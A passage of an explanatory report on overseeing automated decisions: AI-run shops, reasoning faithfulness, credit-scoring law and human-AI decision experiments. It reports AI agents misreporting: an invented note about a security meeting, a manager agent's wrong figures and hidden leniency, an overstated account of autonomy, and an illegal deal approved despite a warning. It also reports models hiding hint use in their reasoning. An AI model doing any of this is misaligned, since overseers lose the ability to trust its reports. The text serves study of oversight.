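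For an operator, the agent's false note is more worrying than its claim to be wearing a blazer. An agent relies on its notes to remember facts from week to week, and a busy manager might read them to catch up. This note gave a neat but invented explanation for some strange behaviour. Anthropic's staff could easily find out that their own security team had held no such meeting, but a note about a phone call with a supplier would have been harder to check.

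### New tools, a new boss and a profit

Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a much better business. Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The shop opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

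According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before answering a customer. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. The procedure also made the agent easier to predict, because someone who knew about it could expect a quote to cover the cost even if they knew nothing about the neural network.

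Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive, set targets and approve Claudius's financial decisions. Seymour Cash wrote strict messages but was less strict in its decisions. In one message, it forbade any price with a margin under 50%. In the same message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

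| What Anthropic counted | After Seymour Cash arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Requests to treat a customer leniently | About eight approved for each one refused |

Seymour refused more than a hundred such requests, so it must have approved more than 800. An operator who read only its messages or counted only the discounts would have expected a tough manager, but a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite its chief executive. It also notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, which is a reason to be cautious about having one agent check another's log.

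Both agents also approved a deal to fix the price of onions months ahead. The plan was clear, down to who would pay whom if the price moved, but someone could have read all of it without noticing that the deal was illegal. A 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and an employee told the agents that the deal was illegal before they went through with it.

The record does not show what turned the losses into profits, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions in overlapping steps while its employees grew tired of haggling. Luo and colleagues could measure what their cooling controller saved because they alternated it with the old rules from day to day, but nobody compared the two versions of Claudius this way. Staff also could not fully explain some smaller results, such as why hats with the shop's own brand name sold so cheaply.

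### A shop with employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent at each of the company's businesses assigns work to other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, so an investigator may have to piece together several agents' records.

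Thirteen days after the opening, Luna published its own account, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. Someone on an internet forum had asked for logs that would separate Luna's decisions from people's. The post includes no logs. It describes "dozens of decisions daily", most of them without human input, and lists a few, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changes to the staff schedule. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, which the post doesn't mention. Both accounts may be true if the listed orders were small, but a reader of the post would overestimate how much Luna did alone.

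Luna made some basic mistakes. SFist (2026) reports that it failed to schedule any staff for the opening day, and it also ordered too many candles, according to a Bloomberg headline a week later (*An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

That month Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as calling this the first such case it knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until people at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed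 and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

The written policy and 17 late arrivals in the last day of this record explain the dismissal well, but they don't explain why the same policy and lateness had led only to warnings for months. Presumably the policy was in Luna's stored notes but not in its context window during those months. If so, the outcome for the next employee who is often late will depend on whether something brings the policy back into its context window, and nobody could learn that from reading the policy. Luna's April post had been a better guide, since it promised to work with a struggling employee before considering dismissal.

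Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, run by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's report that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The reason for the tomato order is clear and true, but the order was still a mistake that any barista could have prevented. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini and that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

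### More records than anyone can read

If "dozens" means 30 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking Luna's decisions would take an hour a day, or about 120 hours over the four months before the dismissal. One shop could manage that, but a company with 200 such agents would need 25 people checking decisions full time.

The number of records also grows when agents deal with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week experiment in December 2025, agents with $100 each made 186 deals, buying and selling employees' belongings on their behalf. Someone who wanted to know whether a snowboard had sold for a fair price might have to read the failed negotiations as well as the successful one.

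Counting entries in the log takes less time than reading them and can reveal more. Anthropic learned from totals how lenient Seymour Cash was, which no single approval could have shown. But an operator has to decide what to count. The fall in discounts would have been misleading if Anthropic had not also counted refunds, which rose. An operator can also have a language model read the log and summarise it, but the summary may have the same gaps as the agent's own notes.

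### Does the reasoning text name the cause?

An operator could read an agent's reasoning text to learn why it gave a discount, instead of working it out from hundreds of cases, but only if the text reflects how the agent actually decided. In the screening models that Karvonen and Marks tested, race and gender shifted decisions but never appeared in the reasoning text.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought it was right. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged using it. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Anthropic's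 first shop, acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on the harder of the two question sets.

The case for relying on reasoning text is that models need it for hard tasks. A model comparing five suppliers with different prices, delivery charges and minimum orders will usually do better if it writes down intermediate results and builds on them. If it misreads a delivery charge, the mistake will appear in the text. But if a hint gives away the answer, the model has nothing to work out and can use the hint without mentioning it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint was so complicated that the models had to work through it to use it, their reasoning text almost always showed that they had done so.

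This defence is weakest for the kind of decision that cost Claudius money. An agent can agree to a discount without reasoning step by step, so it could write that it was rewarding loyalty when the real cause was the customer's pushy tone. An operator can probably trust the reasoning behind a complicated order more than the reasoning behind the fiftieth small favour. Even if the agent gave its real reason for each favour, someone would still have to add the favours up.

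These experiments also used models from 2025, and the rates may be quite different for the agents companies run now. An operator can test a current agent more directly by restoring the text that was in its context window, changing one thing, such as the customer's tone, and rerunning the step several times. An agent's log makes this easier than it was with Talenteria's scores, as long as the operator has kept a record of that text.

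The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects this kind of oversight to get harder. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that current methods, including reading a model's reasoning, mostly work well but depend on features of present systems that are likely to erode.

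## Credit scoring: what courts and laws accept as an explanation

A company that refuses someone credit often has a legal duty to explain the decision to that person, so courts and legislators have had to decide what counts as an explanation. The leading European ruling concerns someone who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

### A phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian phone company turned down a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she might not pay. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

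Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a credit score and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. It claimed the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges saw clear signs that the explanation was false, because it suggested that her credit was very good, while the real assessment had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

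An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. The list would have revealed something about the company's strategy as well as its decision about CK.

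### What the EU's highest court required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much the GDPR entitled CK to know. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a company is not excused because its system is complicated. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

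The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what CK should get.

The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful to the process that was used. Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real result and, if the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy, why that result differed from the one it gave CK. A lender that relies on a post hoc method such as LIME may therefore run a legal risk whenever LIME's simple model gives a different result from the real one.

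If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that countries cannot settle the matter in advance. CK might still never see the formula, but someone independent could check whether the explanation matched it. That person would need to understand the formula, which is why the Vienna court had needed an expert.

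### When a score counts as a decision

Credit agencies could once also defend themselves by saying that they only supplied scores and left the decisions to others. The German agency SCHUFA made this argument to a woman who had been refused a loan. It told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU rejected the argument. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

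Whether the ruling applies depends on how much the bank relies on the score. If loan officers regularly approve people with low scores after looking at other evidence, the score may not count as a decision. To find out whether the ruling applies, a bank would have to count those approvals, because officers who always follow the score may sincerely believe that they don't.

These two rulings mainly help the people being scored. The agency that calculates the score must explain it, so the phone company's staff could keep refusing customers without understanding why any of them scored badly.

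### Three explanations for one applicant

Suppose a credit agency estimates the chance *p* that an applicant will fail to pay, using this invented formula:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -4 + 0.8m + 0.3q + 0.15n - 0.1y$$

Here *m* is the number of missed payments in the past two years, *q* is the number of credit applications in the past six months, *n* is the percentage of households in the applicant's postcode with unpaid debts, and *y* is the number of years at the current address. The phone company refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%. An applicant has missed one payment, applied for credit twice, and lived for two years at an address in a postcode where 10% of households have unpaid debts. The right-hand side comes to −1.3, which means a risk of 21%, so the company refuses them.

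| Explanation | What the applicant gets | Would it satisfy the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The equation and the four values | No, if the applicant gets nothing else |
| Top factors | "Your postcode, a missed payment and recent credit applications" | Probably not |
| Counterfactual | "Without the missed payment, your risk would have been 11% and we would have accepted you" | Possibly, but it omits the postcode |

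Of these explanations, only the formula would let the applicant check the whole calculation, but most people could not use it. The list of top factors is easy to read but leaves out how each fact affected the result, so it is not much better than the statement about equal weights that the Austrian court found inadequate. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used "and how they have been used".

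The counterfactual gives the applicant something useful, but the agency has chosen which fact to mention. The applicant may have a much better reason to object to the use of the postcode. German law, for example, forbids scores based only on address data and requires companies to notify people before using such data in a score. An applicant who knows only about the missed payment cannot raise that objection. A fuller explanation would name all four facts and the 15% limit, then show what happens when each fact changes:

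| Change | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | Refused |
| No missed payment | 11% | Accepted |
| One credit application instead of two | 17% | Refused |
| 5% of households with unpaid debts instead of 10% | 11% | Accepted |
| Seven years at the address instead of two | 14% | Accepted |

This table would probably satisfy the court, and a loan officer could use it too. But it would not show whether the formula wrongly refuses more people from one ethnic group than another, or whether this applicant would have paid.

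SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post about the ruling, describes several recent papers that question the ruling's practical value. In one, a Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In another, three researchers in Germany argue that people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong. Even with that limit, an explanation can help to expose a mistake. CK's case reached the CJEU partly because what Dun & Bradstreet had told her was inconsistent with the refusal.

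### What the AI Act asks of operators

The EU's AI Act also requires operators, which it calls deployers, to have some understanding of the systems they use. It treats systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so four provisions apply.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developer | A system whose output operators can interpret, with instructions that cover its limits | 2 December 2027 |
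| Article 14 | Developer | A design that lets people oversee the system, notice when they rely on it too much, and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Operator | Following the instructions and giving oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Operator | Explaining the system's role and the main elements of a decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026, apparently |

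Articles 13 and 14 require that a loan officer be able to interpret the score and know when the system tends to fail. But they do not seem to require the officer to be able to describe the system's strategy, such as which kinds of customer it turns away over a year.

The first three provisions were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses.

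It is doubtful whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act yet. The article is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so it seems to apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

The Act also has a large exemption for older systems. For a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but a private lender could keep an old scoring system for years without taking on these duties. Borrowers would still have their rights under the GDPR.

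### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a statement, called an *adverse action notice*, that is "specific" and gives the "principal reason(s)", as WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* explains.

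The invented applicant's notice might list a missed payment and the number of recent credit applications. The regulation's official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. An accurate list of top factors could therefore be lawful in the United States even though a court in Vienna would probably reject it.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying any. In effect, a lender that could not explain a model's refusals could not lawfully use the model to refuse people. The CFPB's later *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addressed lenders that used such models and picked their reasons from the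 checklist on a sample form.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not dispute the documents' conclusions. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so lenders must still meet it even when their models are complex, although the official statement saying so has been withdrawn.

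A change in 2026 matters more for understanding a lender's strategy. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule in force since 21 July removed the regulation's "effects test", which covered lending rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. Nobody can find such an effect by reading one applicant's notice. Cooley's list of the rule's three main changes does not include the duty to give reasons, so a lender must still explain each refusal, but the regulation no longer holds it responsible for an unintended pattern in those refusals. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* criticises the change and treats the CFPB's reading of the Act as an assertion, which suggests the question may return to the courts.

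Regulators are still interested in such patterns. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that a week later the campaign group Better Markets complained that another federal bank regulator's AI guidance ignored the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons.

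Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct errors. The invented applicant would then learn that the postcode counted, though not necessarily how much. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has also adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection.

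### Opacity as a choice

Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA both refused to explain their scores on the grounds of trade secrecy, so in Burrell's terms the obstacle was secrecy rather than complexity. The Vienna court's expert could list the formula, factor values and ranges that CK needed, which suggests that Dun & Bradstreet's calculation was fairly simple.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that this is common. They think people often overstate how much technical complexity prevents disclosure, and they focus on opacity that companies and public bodies choose. A *principal-agent problem* arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has interests of their own. Here the agent is the lender or agency making decisions, and the principal is the public. A lender may keep its formula secret to protect a valuable invention, or because the formula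 is biased or carelessly designed, and outsiders cannot tell which. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that decision-makers should not be left to decide for themselves how much to disclose.

One proposal is to start by disclosing error rates, which reveal nothing about the formula that an applicant or competitor could exploit. If a lender wrongly refused 10% of reliable payers in one group and 25% in another, the gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the lender would have to justify itself to avoid disclosing more. The same presumption would arise if the errors fell mostly on one side, for example if the lender rarely accepted bad payers but often refused good ones. This pattern might suit the lender, which loses money on a bad loan but may barely notice a good customer it turned away.

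Under the proposal, the public would learn about the lender's strategy, which it cannot learn from an adverse action notice. But the proposal would be hard to carry out in credit because lenders, like employers, rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. To find out, a lender would have to lend to some of them as an experiment or learn how they did with loans from other lenders.

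### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies often object that people will game a formula they understand. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can happen, but they count as gaming only behaviour that gets people results they don't deserve. The invented applicant would become a better risk by paying every bill on time. Registering at a cousin's address in a richer postcode would be gaming, because it lowers the estimated risk without changing the actual risk. A lender could therefore explain the effect of missed payments freely and still have a reason to be careful about explaining the effect of the postcode. It could also ask whether a factor so easy to fake should count at all.

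Secrecy may not even protect accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg cite research by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, who found that making an algorithm transparent can improve its predictions even if some people game it.

Disclosing a formula could also expose a trade secret, letting a competitor copy it without paying to develop it. Cofone and Strandburg respond that disclosure can vary by audience. A regulator might see the formula, the public might see the error rates, and an applicant might see the reasons for their own refusal. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets is similar. Such partial disclosure weakens the case for refusing to give any explanation, but it requires regulators to have the staff to examine what they receive.

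Some systems are too complex for anyone to follow. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the owners of these systems can still disclose the main design choices and the characteristics of the training data. A regulator could use that information to look for likely faults, but CK would not learn from it why she was refused a phone contract.

### Whether complex models predict better

A lender may also choose an opaque model because it makes fewer mistakes. The gain in accuracy varies across the cases in earlier sections, though defenders of readable models often say it is small. Readable rules came close to XGBoost's accuracy in the kidney case, and Herrmann and Pallez's short rules slightly outperformed evolved programs at bin packing. But BCOOLER clearly beat Trane's hand-written rules, and no short list of rules plays Go nearly as well as KataGo.

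Credit scoring is probably more like the kidney study than like Go, because the model makes one prediction from a limited number of recorded facts. If so, a lender that gives up its opaque model may lose little accuracy. But for a lender with a million applicants, losing even one percentage point would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions. Some of these would deny loans to people who would have repaid them, even if the lender could explain each denial clearly.

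A lender can measure this trade-off by building the best readable model it can and testing it against the opaque model on the same past loans. If the opaque model does no better, the lender gains no accuracy by using it.

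## Studies of whether explanations help operators

The AI Act assumes that a loan officer can interpret a credit score, notice when they rely on it too much, and override it. Explanations are supposed to help with all three, but may help with some more than others. An officer who is good at predicting what the system will do, following it when it is right, or overruling it when it is wrong may be bad at the other two. Following wrong advice is called *over-reliance*.

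A study that counts only how often people agree with a system can't show whether an explanation helped them. Suppose a system is right about 80 of every 100 applicants. An officer who always follows it gets 80 right without understanding it. Another officer corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes but also overrules 15 of its correct decisions, and gets 75 right.

### Pricing flats with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured the three abilities separately. In four experiments, 3,800 paid online volunteers estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. All of them saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone with a model saw essentially the same predictions. However, some people could see the model's formula and others couldn't, and the formula used either two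 of the facts or all eight. The short version was

$$\text{price} = \text{constant} + 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet}$$

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. For each flat, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

| Ability | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
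| Predicting the model | Gap between the person's guess and the model's prediction | Smallest for people who saw the two-fact formula |
| Following good advice | Gap between the person's estimate and the prediction, for ordinary flats | No significant difference between the visible two-fact formula and the hidden eight-fact one |
| Overruling bad advice | The same gap, for a flat the model overpriced | Smaller for people who saw a formula, so they corrected the model less |

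The flat that the model overpriced had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who had a model priced this flat higher than those who didn't, and those who could see the formula stayed closest to the bad prediction (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same results.

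People with a model priced the ordinary flats more accurately than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions, so better explanations could have helped. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were slightly more confident in the model than people whose eight-fact formula was hidden, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. Although people who saw the eight-fact formula had the most information, they found the model harder to predict than the other groups did and made larger errors on ordinary flats.

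The visible formula did help the researchers, who could see that it would overvalue bathrooms and invented the three-bathroom flat to exploit this. A formula can therefore be useful to someone looking for faults even if it distracts someone pricing a dozen flats.

### People and AI together

Flat prices are only one task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

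$$g = \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

On average, people and AI systems working together performed worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size (*g*) of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference would be about 2.3 points. The combination did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64.

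Explanations made almost no difference to how well people performed with AI. People working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one), but they did better than people alone (*g* = 0.62 with an explanation and 0.65 without one).

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 69%. With the same design, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI again with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the operators who most need a system's help are the least able to tell when it is wrong, and the explanations in these experiments didn't make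 up for that.

An update partly changes the finding on explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, such as language models. The October run covered 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation.

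That gain is relative to people working alone. People using a good AI could achieve it by copying the AI more often, so it doesn't show that they got better at catching its mistakes. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link as something to test.

### Explanations written by language models

Two recent sets of experiments examined following an AI's advice and overruling it separately, with different results. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online volunteers to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

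None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, whether its prediction was right or wrong. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with a neutral explanation, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles, though these differences may be due to chance.

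Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that whether explanations help depends on the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised only their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. A second experiment, with 100 people, also found no significant benefit from explanations on these puzzles.

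The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten questions correctly. Each row of the table represents 20 people.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
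| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the people given the language model's explanations did better than the AI's 60% accuracy. They followed the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

One likely reason for the different results is that a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, and may notice if a step doesn't follow. When the explanation for predicting that a student will pass is that the student studies five hours a week, the reader can check the hours but not whether they are enough. Recruiters and loan officers usually have the same problem, since the facts in an explanation may all be true and the prediction still wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with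 Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the research on explanations and reliance as conflicting, and differences between tasks could account for some of the conflict.

### Following a biased recruiter's assistant

The hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks showed that a language model can favour one group without mentioning it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people reviewing recommendations biased in this way would correct them. They recruited online volunteers in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them.

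In each round, people had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally well qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers included a fifth, clearly unqualified candidate to hide the study's purpose and to catch people who weren't paying attention. The first round had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate bias on tests of real models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

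| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

People resisted only the severe bias, and only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant were influenced by some of them.

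Because the four candidates were equally qualified, no single choice between them was a mistake. A reviewer who judged each recommendation on its merits would have had nothing to overrule, and the bias would have shown only in the totals. Having even a careful person approve every shortlist is therefore weak protection against a biased strategy.

Before choosing candidates, some people took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked racial groups with high or low status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% in this group and suggests that employers could use such tests in training. The evidence for this is weak. Wilson and colleagues found that the order of the tasks had an overall effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the specific comparisons behind the 13% figure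 was statistically significant.

### Do trained staff behave like volunteers?

Volunteers who spend 20 minutes on a task for a few dollars may take less care than someone whose job depends on it. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, experts and non-experts lost equally when combined with AI, but the 2026 update found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. In the hiring experiment, people who had hired or managed staff were no better at resisting the AI than people who hadn't.

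Experiments with doctors have also had conflicting results. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients in written cases. Seeing an AI's suggestion changed the doses they chose, but adding a simple explanation of which facts had most affected the suggestion had no further effect. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were didn't match how much the explanations had influenced their decisions, so a hospital can't rely on asking its staff to find out whether explanations work.

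Explanations did help radiologists in an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had heat maps marking the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the AI than when they had the AI's output alone. A heat map shows radiologists where to look, and they can then judge whether a lesion is there. That makes it more like the explanation of a logic question than a list of factors behind a dose.

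Many other medical studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in most of the studies it covered. It warns that this trust may be excessive and that explanations are not a reliable way to detect errors.

Staff doing their real jobs seem harder to sway than volunteers. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two equally good models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for more than 70% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one made no meaningful difference to an applicant's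 chance of admission, even when the scores were far apart.

This is good evidence that the officers weren't simply following the score. They also had essays and recommendation letters, which the models didn't use, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough signal. The volunteers in the hiring experiment had only short CVs and four minutes. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may be closer to the volunteers than to the officers. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites research in which AI suggestions made decisions under time pressure faster but less accurate.

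The admissions study can't show whether the officers judged better than the models, since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. Lee and colleagues summarise studies of other professions, which show that ignoring a system can help or harm. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between how often Black and White children's cases went forward from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Other research found that child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges were more likely to override the recommended bail terms with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants.

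Agreement with a system is also a poor measure of its influence in real jobs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 70% of the time. But they might have made most of those decisions without it. According to Lee and colleagues, a randomised trial of the same tool found that giving it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions.

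### Drivers who have to explain the route

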